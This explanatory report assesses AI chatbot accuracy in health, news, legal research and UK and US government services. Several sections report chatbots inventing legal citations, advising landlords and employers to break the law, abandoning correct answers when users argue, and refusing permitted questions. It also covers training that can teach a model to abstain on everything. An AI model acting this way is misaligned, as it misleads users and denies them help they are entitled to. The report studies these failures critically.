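Users often did not know what information the model needed. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News that people tend to give their information a little at a time instead of telling the whole story. A doctor would ask questions to get the rest, but the models tended to answer using only what they had. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* quotes another research team's similar finding that clinicians keep several possibilities open while language models "collapse prematurely into single answers".

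Small differences in wording changed the reply. Two participants described the same brain bleed to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model correctly told them to get help at once. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room, advice that could have been fatal. Mahdi says that nobody knows why such changes make so much difference. But the second message didn't say the headache was sudden, and doctors treat a sudden, severe headache as a warning sign of a bleed. GPT-4o could have asked how quickly the pain came on.

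Finally, participants had to pick the right advice out of the reply. The models often mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and Steyvers and colleagues found that people are poor at telling the two apart. Participants sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis.

The fall from 95% to under 35% is the trial's best-known result, but the results on what action to take matter more to patients, who can get to hospital in time without knowing the name of their condition. The models alone chose the right action only 56% of the time. Perfect communication would have improved people's results by about 12 points and still left them wrong in more than four cases out of ten, so much of the failure came from the models themselves.

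The participants were also not ill. A person with a headache can say when it started, whereas a participant could only look for that detail in a written scenario. But the scenario gave participants the relevant facts, and a real patient may not realise that a stiff neck is relevant. The first difference could make chatbots do worse in the trial than with real patients, and the second could make them do better. The trial can't show which effect is larger. It tested models that were current in late 2024 and had no group that consulted a doctor, so it supports only the conclusion that those chatbots were no better than what people already used.

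### Letting the chatbot ask the questions

If users don't know what to mention, a chatbot could interview them. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google on people with real symptoms. They randomly assigned 13,917 participants to talk, through the Fitbit app, to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. Two worked through the questions that medical students learn to ask, such as when a pain started and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own follow-up questions.

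A version succeeded if its list of five diagnoses included the one the participant reported receiving from a health professional. The four versions that sought more information were on average 27.57% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. Versions succeeded in 77.5% of cases with the medical-school questions and 72.1% with the model's own questions, a difference small enough to be chance. Whether a chatbot asks questions seems to matter more than which ones it asks.

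Clinicians who read the same interview transcripts did worse than the chatbot at listing possible diagnoses. In a sample of 517 cases, other clinicians compared three lists without knowing who had written them, and ranked the chatbot's best more than half the time. However, the clinicians who wrote the competing lists could not question or examine the patients themselves, which doctors normally do when making a diagnosis.

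This is good evidence, from real patients, that the first of the losses in the Oxford study can be repaired. It doesn't address the last one, because Breda and colleagues graded the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what people did after reading it. Someone can read a list of five that includes the right diagnosis, wrongly decide they have a migraine, and go to bed. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Only 1,228 participants reported a professional's diagnosis, so the accuracy figures leave out most of the people whose symptoms cleared up before they saw a professional, for whom "do nothing" was the best advice.

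### Strong diagnosis in simulated cases

The most favourable results for current systems come from studies with no lay user. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its Diagnostic Orchestrator, MAI-DxO, which has a language model play a panel of doctors who debate what to ask and which tests to order. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83.2% of the time and generalist physicians 36.1%. On 325 emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. The physicians could consult reference materials.

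*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the method. The system starts with two or three sentences about a patient. It can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A separate model, the Gatekeeper, holds the complete case file and reveals a finding only in reply to a specific request. If the file lacks a test result, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible one, because a refusal could reveal that the test is irrelevant. Another model marks the final diagnosis against the published one.

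This improves on a test that presents the whole case at once, because the system has to work out what information it needs. One patient in the study had become intoxicated in hospital. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, named an antibiotic as the suspected cause, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis. The panel asked whether the patient had swallowed hand sanitizer, which he had.

But the Gatekeeper is an ideal patient because it has the entire file, interprets every question correctly and answers in clinical language. A real patient might describe a sudden headache only as "terrible". The 83% therefore corresponds to the 95% that Oxford's models scored on their own, and it doesn't measure how far the result would fall if a worried person were answering the questions. The simulation also doesn't test whether a patient would understand the diagnosis, believe it or act on it.

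Nori and colleagues point out that none of their journal patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they could not measure false alarms. The emergency cases are closer to everyday medicine, but all of those patients were later admitted to hospital, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*. Most people who ask a chatbot about a headache have nothing serious. Suppose one in 500 of them has a bleed, and a chatbot catches every bleed but also sends 5% of the others to hospital. Out of 10,000 people, it would correctly send 20 and needlessly send 499. Neither set of cases can show whether MAI-DxO would do better or worse than that.

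The answer key for the emergency cases may also contain mistakes. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the cases and corrected the baseline diagnosis in 13 (18%). If the unreviewed cases have a similar share of errors, some of the system's and the physicians' answers were wrongly marked as correct or incorrect.

Unlike the audits, the study included a comparison with professionals, but they were generalists working alone. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that specialists or teams would normally handle cases like those in the journal. The outlet also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 78.9% on the journal cases with only a short prompt, and that the panel added about four points. The 78.9% figure is perhaps more interesting for the public, because it means that most of the ability came from a model anyone could have used.

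A different study in *Science*, from April 2026, used information about real emergency-room patients. An OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Here too, the model received a medical profile and history that someone else had compiled. An expert quoted by Medical Brief warned that the result does not show that the public should use freely available AI tools instead of medical advice.

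Microsoft has announced a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO directly, alongside their normal care. The study would test conversations with patients, but not the situation of someone alone at home who has to decide whether to call an ambulance and might argue with the answer. Kim and colleagues found that a model can abandon many of its correct answers when users argue with it.

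### News answers and who takes the blame

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published the largest audit of chatbots' answers about news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers.

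An issue could be a factual error, poor sourcing, missing context or a failure to separate opinion from fact. Poor sourcing was the most common. The journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, such as a missing reference or a claim credited to an outlet that had not made it. They found major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20%. Some assistants still named Francis as the current pope after his death. The 20% figure is therefore a better measure of how often chatbots get the facts wrong than the more widely quoted 45%.

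Sourcing also explains why the assistants ranked as they did. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than twice the share of any other assistant, mainly because of its references. This doesn't mean that three quarters of what Gemini said was false, but faulty references are a serious problem in a news product because readers need them to check its claims.

The EBU and the BBC did not apply the same grading to search results or the broadcasters' own reports. Journalism also contains errors, so the results don't show how much accuracy a reader loses by asking an assistant instead. The graders worked for organisations whose articles the assistants were summarising, so they were well qualified to spot distortions but had a stake in the results.

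The BBC published an audience survey alongside the audit. Just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they trusted AI to summarise the news accurately. When a summary contained a mistake, people blamed the news provider as well as the AI developer, even if the assistant had introduced the mistake. The survey measured only stated trust, but the finding about blame should worry any organisation whose information chatbots repeat. If a general-purpose chatbot gives Maria the wrong closing date and cites the council's website, she may well blame the council.

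NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, measures something narrower, which is how often chatbots repeat false claims. In its August 2025 audit, it tested ten leading chatbots on ten false claims circulating online, using three prompts for each claim. One prompt asked about the claim neutrally. Another assumed that it was true, as a misled reader might. The third was one that a person trying to produce misinformation might write, such as a request for an article that presented the claim as fact. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 35% of their replies, up from 18% a year earlier.

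These prompts are loaded, so the 35% figure doesn't show how often chatbots answer ordinary news questions falsely. The figure also combines misleading users with writing propagandists' articles on request, which is harmful but doesn't mislead the person who asked.

The change over the year is more informative, because NewsGuard used the same three kinds of prompt both times. In August 2024 the chatbots gave no substantive answer to 31% of the prompts. A year later they answered every one, and NewsGuard linked the change to their new access to web search. In many cases, though, the chatbots' searches found the false claim itself. Since no prompt went unanswered, correct rebuttals must also have risen, from 51% to 65%. With one point deducted for each falsehood, the net score per 100 prompts barely moved, from 33 to 30. With three points deducted, it fell from −3 to −40.

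### Invented citations and legal research tools

Court records are an unusual source of evidence on chatbots' confident false answers, because legal citations are easy to check and the other side has a reason to check them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, a lawyer filed a document citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. He had asked the chatbot whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

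Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of such cases from around the world. It passed 500 entries before the end of 2025. Each entry is a decision in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Most involve citations that don't exist, but the database also includes false quotations. The people responsible include both lawyers and litigants representing themselves.

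The total can't be turned into an error rate. It leaves out every invention that nobody noticed or that a judge chose not to mention, and nobody knows how many filings used a chatbot and contained no mistakes. The count could rise even while the models improve, because more people use chatbots, judges have become more alert, or both. The database does show that checking often fails in practice, even among professionals who have a duty to check and could do so in minutes.

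Legal publishers sell research tools that retrieve real cases before answering, which ought to prevent inventions. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put just over 200 questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Depending on the tool, between 17% and 33% of the answers contained a hallucination, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. They counted an answer if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it. (This is a share of all answers, so it isn't comparable with the hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience.)

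A real case cited for a point it does not support is harder to catch than an invented one, because anyone who looks it up will find that it exists. Some of the questions also contained a mistake by the user. One was why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the US Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. She had joined the majority, but one of the tools answered as if she had dissented and added further errors.

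That study compared the tools with a general chatbot but not with lawyers. Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, included lawyers in an October 2025 report on legal research. ChatGPT and three specialised legal products each got about 80% of the answers right, while lawyers who answered the same questions got about 70%. Vendors could choose whether to take part, so the result may make the industry look better than it is. The questions were also already framed as legal research problems.

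People without a lawyer find that framing the hardest part. A tenant who asks whether her landlord can evict her may not know that the answer depends on the type of tenancy or the date on the notice, just as the participants in Oxford did not know which symptoms to mention. Neither legal study gave the tools to people like her, or compared the outcome with using a search engine, asking an advice charity or getting no help.

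## Studies and failures of public-service chatbots

People who ask about eviction, childcare support or a tax bill usually want to know how published rules apply to their household. Answers to these questions are easier to check than many medical answers, because an official text normally settles them, but small mistakes can be expensive.

### What makes official information different

A rough answer may be enough for someone trying to understand how income tax works, but a fee, deadline or income limit has to be exact. Broome (2026), in *How we’re preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, reports an example from two officials at the UK's Department for Business and Trade. Google's AI summary gave the cost of setting up a small charity as £40 by post or £13 online, but the officials pointed out that incorporating a company had cost £124 by post or £100 online since 1 February 2026.

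The right answer also depends on who is asking and where they live. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the repeated answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. However, chatbots sometimes gave outdated policies or figures as current, and several presented the rules of one UK nation as if they applied in all four.

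People can lose money or rights when a chatbot is wrong about their entitlements. Someone wrongly told that they qualify may have a claim rejected or face a penalty, which at least reveals the error. But someone wrongly told that they don't qualify may never discover the mistake, because if they never apply, they get no refusal to appeal.

A government chatbot's answers also carry the state's name. None of the trust experiments described earlier measured how much difference that makes. But the tax expert Dan Neidle said that GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, "gives the impression it provides advice", according to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*. The government says the chatbot offers only information.

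### General chatbots on questions about UK services

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a research organisation in London, led the largest test of how well ordinary models answer such questions. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) collected 2,781 pages from GOV.UK, the UK government's website, and had an AI model use them to write 22,066 questions with reference answers, for imaginary people of different ages, incomes and regions. The wording imitated real posts on forums such as Reddit. Seven models each answered 7,355 of these questions, and four ChatGPT models answered 500.

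To score a reply, software splits it into separate claims and checks each one against the facts in the reference answer. Precision is the share of the reply's claims that the reference supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, up to a maximum of 1. The score, called F1@K, combines them:

2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the reference contains eight facts and a chatbot makes ten claims, six of them supported, its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.75 and its score is 0.67. The score isn't an accuracy rate, because a true statement missing from the reference lowers it as much as a false one.

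The table shows scores for five of the 11 models, tested without example answers in the prompt. The fourth column is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from one question to the next.

| Model | Average score | Median score | Variation | Extra claims per reply | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 16.6 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 6.7 | 0.2% |
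| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 5.4 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 14.2 | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 5.7 | 1.4% |

ChatGPT 5.2 had a higher median than the other four models but a lower average than three of them, so its typical answer was excellent and its worst answers were very bad. The paper doesn't give the full distribution, but one pattern that would roughly fit the published average and variation is about 15% of answers scoring zero and the rest about 0.95. A user who had seen several good answers from such a model would have little warning of the next bad one.

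Models almost never abstained. The highest rate in any run was 1.58%, and the software that detects abstentions flags about 0.67% of ordinary answers by mistake, so some of the lower rates may consist entirely of false alarms. Kimi K2 abstained most often and had the lowest average score. Majithia and colleagues suggest that its abstentions may be worth encouraging, since it sometimes abstained when it lacked an answer.

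The Open Data Institute gives examples of the errors behind low scores. One of OpenAI's open models said that Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people bringing up a child whose parents have died, required the claimant to be the guardian of a child who had died. Llama 3.1 8B told a parent that adding an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate required a court order. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available.

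The checker, a small Llama model, may have been generous. A score of 0.92 requires it to find at least 86% of a reply's claims supported, yet Haiku's replies contained on average almost 17 more claims than the reference answers. However, the team found only minor differences between the checker's verdicts and those of people. A model also wrote the reference answers, and three people reviewed only a sample of 100. The tested models had no search or retrieval, so the study tested what they had learned about British rules in training. A product that can look up the right page may do much better.

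### GOV.UK Chat from pilot to launch

GOV.UK Chat retrieves official guidance, uses one of Anthropic's Claude models to write an answer from it, and links to the pages it used. In the first of two public pilots, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in a mobile app over four weeks. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest measurement to 90% in the latest.

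The 90% can't be compared with the ODI scores, because the government's assessors used a stricter rule. They counted an answer as accurate only if it met every standard of published GOV.UK content. Many of the "inaccurate" answers addressed only part of the question, so the share of answers that contained a false statement was presumably below 10%. The Government Digital Service says its chatbot scored higher than popular consumer assistants on questions about government, but it gives no figures for those assistants.

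The team behind the chatbot also produced the accuracy figure, using both experts and automated tools. It reviewed answers to 1,338 questions in the app pilot. If the 90% comes from that review, chance alone could have moved it by only about two percentage points either way. The figures for app users who found the chatbot useful (73%) and who were satisfied (64%) are much less certain, because they seem to come from a survey with only 45 responses.

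The accuracy figure for GOV.UK Chat covers only the questions it answers. It answered 88% of the questions within its scope, after the team taught it to ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous. It left the other 12% unanswered, whereas each general model in the ODI study abstained on less than 2%. This caution can leave users without help. A writer for the consumer organisation Which? asked in several ways how to reduce inheritance tax and never got an answer, according to Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot*.

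The government added the chatbot to its app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and officially launched it on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports "the same level of performance" as in the recent pilot but gives no number. Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users in the week of the launch. They have to opt in to use the chatbot. The Government Digital Service's August update, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), still describes the chatbot as experimental and contains no new accuracy figure.

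Outsiders have run only small tests. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which explains tax to people on low incomes, asked the GOV.UK chatbot common tax questions in May. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a good answer about bank interest and a wrong one about giving a house to a sister. The wrong answer was that no capital gains tax would arise, but the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, which can be taxable. LITRG suspected the chatbot's accuracy on tax was below 90%, but acknowledged that its sample was much smaller than the government's.

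In another of its tests, someone with a pension of £33,000 asked whether they had to pay back their winter fuel payment. The chatbot began with a plain "No". But repayment depends on total income, and a pensioner with another £3,000 from other sources would be over the £35,000 limit. The reply later suggested checking this and linked to the right page, but a reader who stopped after the first line would have missed it.

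Neidle's best-known question was how a £1,000 pay rise would affect the eligibility of someone earning £99,000 for tax-free childcare. The chatbot replied that they would still qualify because, as LBC quotes it, "the scheme does not have an upper income limit". That is false, because people whose expected adjusted net income is over £100,000 do not qualify, as the Public Sector Network explains. Adjusted net income can differ from salary, so the chatbot needed to ask about it. If the salary was the person's only income and there were no deductions, the chatbot's conclusion was right, because the rise would take them exactly to the limit. But the false reason could mislead the same parent at the next pay rise.

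Retrieval can't supply information that is missing from the source pages. GOV.UK Chat draws on general guidance but not on the tax authority's detailed internal manuals, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). An answer can therefore match its source and still be too simple for an unusual case.

### Counting errors and weighing them

Government helplines receive more than 100,000 calls a day, according to LITRG, which cites the government. If a chatbot answered 100,000 questions with 90% accuracy, it would give 10,000 inaccurate answers. If it answered only 88% of them, as GOV.UK Chat does with questions in its scope, it would give 79,200 accurate answers and 8,800 inaccurate ones, and leave 12,000 questions unanswered. At the same rates, the 15,000 questions from the quiet launch would have produced about 1,300 inaccurate answers.

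These counts treat all errors as equal, whatever harm they could cause. Neidle also asked whether he had to declare the sale of two MacBooks for £1,300. The chatbot replied that it depended on whether the profit was subject to capital gains tax, which he called "stupid" because the tax does not apply to a MacBook. That answer might waste an afternoon, but the answer about the house could leave someone with an unexpected bill for thousands of pounds.

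Suppose one chatbot gives 10,000 inaccurate answers per 100,000. Of these, 9,900 each cost the user £2 in wasted time, and 100 each cost £1,000 in lost benefits or penalties. The total harm is about £120,000. A second chatbot gives only 5,000 inaccurate answers per 100,000, but 500 of them cost £1,000 each and the rest cost £2 each. Its total is £509,000, more than four times as much, even though its accuracy is 95% compared with the first chatbot's 90%.

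To know whether its chatbot is safe, a government needs to grade errors by their consequences. The published accounts of GOV.UK Chat mention that many inaccurate answers were incomplete, but they don't grade errors this way. Omitting a second phone number does little harm, but omitting an income limit could lead someone to spend money they will have to repay.

Whether to trust a chatbot also depends on how good the human alternative is. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, called the chatbot "much more accurate than the human context", according to LBC. That may be true, since helpline staff also make mistakes, but the accounts of the pilots include no accuracy figure for staff. Staff may also help callers explain their circumstances by asking the right questions.

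### What suggestions do to trained staff

A public body can put a person between the chatbot and the public. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested how well this works with 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers help people apply for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food-assistance scheme, but don't decide the claims. They averaged about four years of experience.

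Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP rules. The researchers based the questions on mistakes that government staff make, and specialists in checking SNAP cases verified the answers. A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers varied from 53% to 100% across participants.

Without a chatbot's suggestions, caseworkers got 49% of the questions right. They got 57% right with a chatbot that was 53–73% accurate, 73% with one that was 80–93% accurate, and 76% with one that was 96–100% accurate. Above about 80% accuracy, further improvements in the chatbot helped caseworkers little, because they often rejected correct suggestions.

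The average does not show the effect of each wrong suggestion. The researchers compared participants' accuracy with a correct suggestion, an incorrect one and none, on 35 questions that at least some participants saw with a wrong suggestion. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows how often a chatbot would have to be right for its suggestions to do more good than harm. The calculation uses the same logic as the break-even rule for objections.

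| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Incorrect suggestion | Break-even chatbot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

Bad advice did little harm on hard questions, which caseworkers usually got wrong anyway. On easy questions, a correct suggestion added about 10 points and an incorrect one took away about 45. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time on easy questions would therefore make these caseworkers slightly worse at them. This estimate is very rough because there were only four easy questions. Still, it suggests that a chatbot would help an office more with cases its staff find difficult than with those they already handle well.

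The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. There was almost no correlation (0.04) between how accurate they thought the chatbot was and how accurate it really was. They also followed suggestions about equally often whatever the quality. Because they could not judge the chatbots, they relied too much on bad ones and too little on good ones. Having a member of staff check the answer is therefore a weak safeguard if she has only that answer and her own memory to go on.

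Caseworkers could do better or worse in real offices than in the experiment. They were asked not to look anything up during the experiment, but at work they could consult the manual. However, the researchers chose clear, well-written suggestions, and nobody had to work out what to ask. A real chatbot built for such caseworkers answered 85% of 89 multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% when it had to answer the same questions in its own words.

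### What officials use chatbots for

Officials also use general chatbots for work that the public never sees. *GovChat* (2026), the first collection of their conversations, contains 3,216 chats from 2023 to 2026, obtained through public records requests to 15 state and local jurisdictions in Texas, California, Washington, Georgia and Minnesota. About a fifth of the chats (651) concerned policy analysis, 508 contracts and 319 communication with the public. Others were routine office work such as drafting emails.

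In these conversations, 19% of the chatbots' legal citations were wrong. The researchers also found misstatements of law, and some officials who left value judgements to the chatbot. The 19% figure doesn't show how many errors officials caught before sending a letter or finishing a memo. The records cover only some jurisdictions, so they can't establish how common such use is across the country.

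The public may find it harder to guard against errors from a chatbot used by officials than from a public one. GOV.UK Chat warns users that it can make mistakes, but if an official pastes a chatbot's wrong account of a rule into a letter, the recipient sees a government letter with no such warning.

In Britain, the Home Office uses AI tools to summarise asylum cases and search policy. The Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found higher error rates in later spot checks of the summaries than in the pilot, and that specialists had checked only 0.3% of those produced between April and July. The group campaigns on digital rights and opposes much of this use, so it isn't neutral. Still, its finding is a reason not to assume that a pilot's accuracy will last, and to want an updated figure for GOV.UK Chat.

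### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in 2023, under Mayor Eric Adams, to help business owners with city rules. It ran on Microsoft's cloud service. In 2024 the news organisations The Markup and The City tested it and found it was telling people to break the law. It told landlords they could turn away tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips, according to VICE's *NYC’s New Mayor Is Killing the City’s Faulty, Sketchy Chatbot*. It also said shops could refuse cash, which city law forbids, according to TechRadar's *Mayor Mamdani to axe NYC chatbot for giving false and dangerous responses*.

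These mistakes could harm people who had never used the chatbot. A landlord who followed the advice would risk a penalty, but the tenant would lose the flat. A waiter whose employer took part of the tips would have no way of knowing that the employer was following advice from a city website. User satisfaction surveys would not detect this harm, since the landlord or employer might be pleased with the answer.

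Adams defended the chatbot and promised to fix it. The city warned users not to rely on it for legal or professional advice and restricted the questions it would answer. These changes made it less useful, and TechRadar reports that it continued to give wrong guidance. MyCity was clearly wrong about some basic rules it was meant to explain. However, the journalists chose questions to probe its weaknesses and did not publish an overall error rate, so their tests cannot show whether it was less accurate than GOV.UK Chat.

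Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, announced on 28 January that he would shut down the chatbot. He called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The announcement was part of a plan to close a $12 billion budget gap, though he acknowledged that the saving made almost no difference. The chatbot's page now carries a notice that the "beta test has ended" and directs visitors to the city's main website.

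In October his administration proposed a rule requiring companies that use automated customer service to disclose it, let customers speak to a person and avoid repeatedly giving irrelevant or incorrect information (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). MyCity would probably have struggled to meet the last requirement.

### Who answers for wrong advice

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's bad advice concerns Air Canada. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The airline did not accept applications after travel, and the chatbot's reply linked to the page with the correct policy. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and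 applied within the 90 days, with a screenshot of the conversation, but Air Canada refused to pay.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that its statement was inaccurate or misleading, that it was careless in making the statement, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected the claim because the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

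The tribunal held Air Canada liable even though the chatbot had linked to the correct page, because it saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. In February 2024 it awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since the conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT's release and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked.

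People who rely on GOV.UK Chat may have less protection. According to Which?, a taxpayer who acts on a wrong answer still owes the tax and may face a penalty. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, may be bound by its own wrong advice, but only if the taxpayer had good reason to trust it and applying the law would be unfair enough to count as an abuse of power. HMRC considers whether the advice was clear and unconditional, whether it influenced what the taxpayer did, and whether the taxpayer would lose money.

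GOV.UK Chat shows users repeated warnings to check its answers, with links for doing so, which makes it harder to argue that relying on an answer alone was reasonable. Which? therefore thinks a chatbot's error is unlikely to overturn a penalty. No reported case has tested this. If Which? is right, then as well as encouraging people to check, the warnings leave those who don't to bear the cost of an error. LITRG advises users to take screenshots, which gave Moffatt the evidence to win.

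### No published test under pushback

Nobody appears to have published a test of how a government chatbot responds when a user objects to a correct answer. The ODI asked each question once in its study. Full Fact repeated its questions over several weeks, which tests consistency but not resistance to an objection. The caseworkers in Los Angeles saw fixed suggestions that they could not challenge. The Government Digital Service recorded 508 attempts to make GOV.UK Chat produce harmful or inappropriate replies, and says that its safeguards stopped all of them. But a filter for harmful replies is not designed to detect an ordinary objection, such as a pensioner writing "I'm sure the limit is £40,000".

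The result is hard to predict from other experiments. A chatbot given the official page can check the user's claim against the text, and Yang and colleagues found that models rarely gave way when a claim was easy to refute. But the Claude models, one of which powers GOV.UK Chat, have given way often in some tests. Tang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned most of its right answers in long arguments, though they tested it without GOV.UK Chat's retrieval, instructions or filters.

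*About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the official guidance, says the chatbot uses earlier messages as context for its replies, and recommends clearing them before a new topic to make answers more accurate. The reason may be that old questions confuse the search for the right page. But a user's mistaken claim about an income limit would also remain in the context for the next answer. Whether such claims affect the chatbot's answers will matter more if the Government Digital Service carries out its plan to make it more conversational by March 2027.

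An official chatbot's answer can also change without a user objecting. The US government launched a chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. It answers from official government sources and runs at least partly on Google's Gemini, according to Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*. When asked on the first day whether there had been widespread fraud in the 2020 election, it replied that federal assessments had found none large enough to change the outcome. A day later it declined to answer the same question, as NDTV's *US Government's New AI Chatbot Pulls Back From Debunking Trump* reports.

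It is unclear whether officials had changed the chatbot's settings. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reports that some users got answers and others got refusals, so chance could have played a part. Either way, the election records had not changed overnight. When a government chatbot declines to answer, a user can't tell whether it lacks the information or its operator has instructed it not to answer.

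A test of pushback would take little work to run, because the Government Digital Service already has more than a thousand questions with graded answers. It could object to each correct answer, first without a reason and then with a false one, and object to each incorrect answer by quoting a passage from the right page. The first two objections would measure how often the chatbot abandons a correct answer, and the third would measure how often it corrects a wrong one.

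The likely number of extra errors depends on how often users object. If one user in 20 disputed a correct answer and the chatbot gave way one time in eight, roughly as Lee's small models did with their most confident answers, about 500 of the 79,200 accurate answers per 100,000 questions would become wrong, adding to the existing 8,800 wrong answers. The increase is small, but people probably object most when an answer would cost them money, so these errors could be more serious than average. Both rates are guesses. Which? says the Government Digital Service keeps its conversation logs for 12 months, so it could replace the first guess with a count.

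## Trials of remedies

A remedy can reduce confident errors or reversals under pushback by making a chatbot less useful. A trial therefore has to measure both the reduction and any loss of useful answers, corrections or user approval.

### Training a model to abstain

Kalai and colleagues argued that tests should score a wrong answer below "I don't know". *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied that rule in training. The model answers each training question several times. A right answer earns a point, abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses a point. Training then makes the replies that score above the average for that question more likely.

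In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in this fixed reward. Early in training, a model's attempts at a question are often all either wrong answers or abstentions. The abstentions then earn the highest reward, so the model can learn to abstain on everything before it learns to answer better. Their adaptive scheme rewards abstention only if none of the attempts is right, and penalises it otherwise.

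They compared the two rewards on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using questions people had typed into a search engine. The hallucination rate in the last column follows from the other figures.

| Method | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to abstain if unsure | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 90% |
| Training that rewards only right answers | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 100% |
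| Fixed reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 18% |
| Adaptive reward | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 29% |

The instruction alone achieved little. Compared with training that rewards only right answers, the fixed reward produces 21 fewer right answers and 32 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, and the adaptive reward produces 14 fewer right answers and 27 fewer wrong ones. Gao and colleagues prefer the adaptive reward. It produces about eight more right answers than the fixed one but also five more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For a question about a grant's closing date, the more cautious model, trained with the fixed reward, would probably serve people better.

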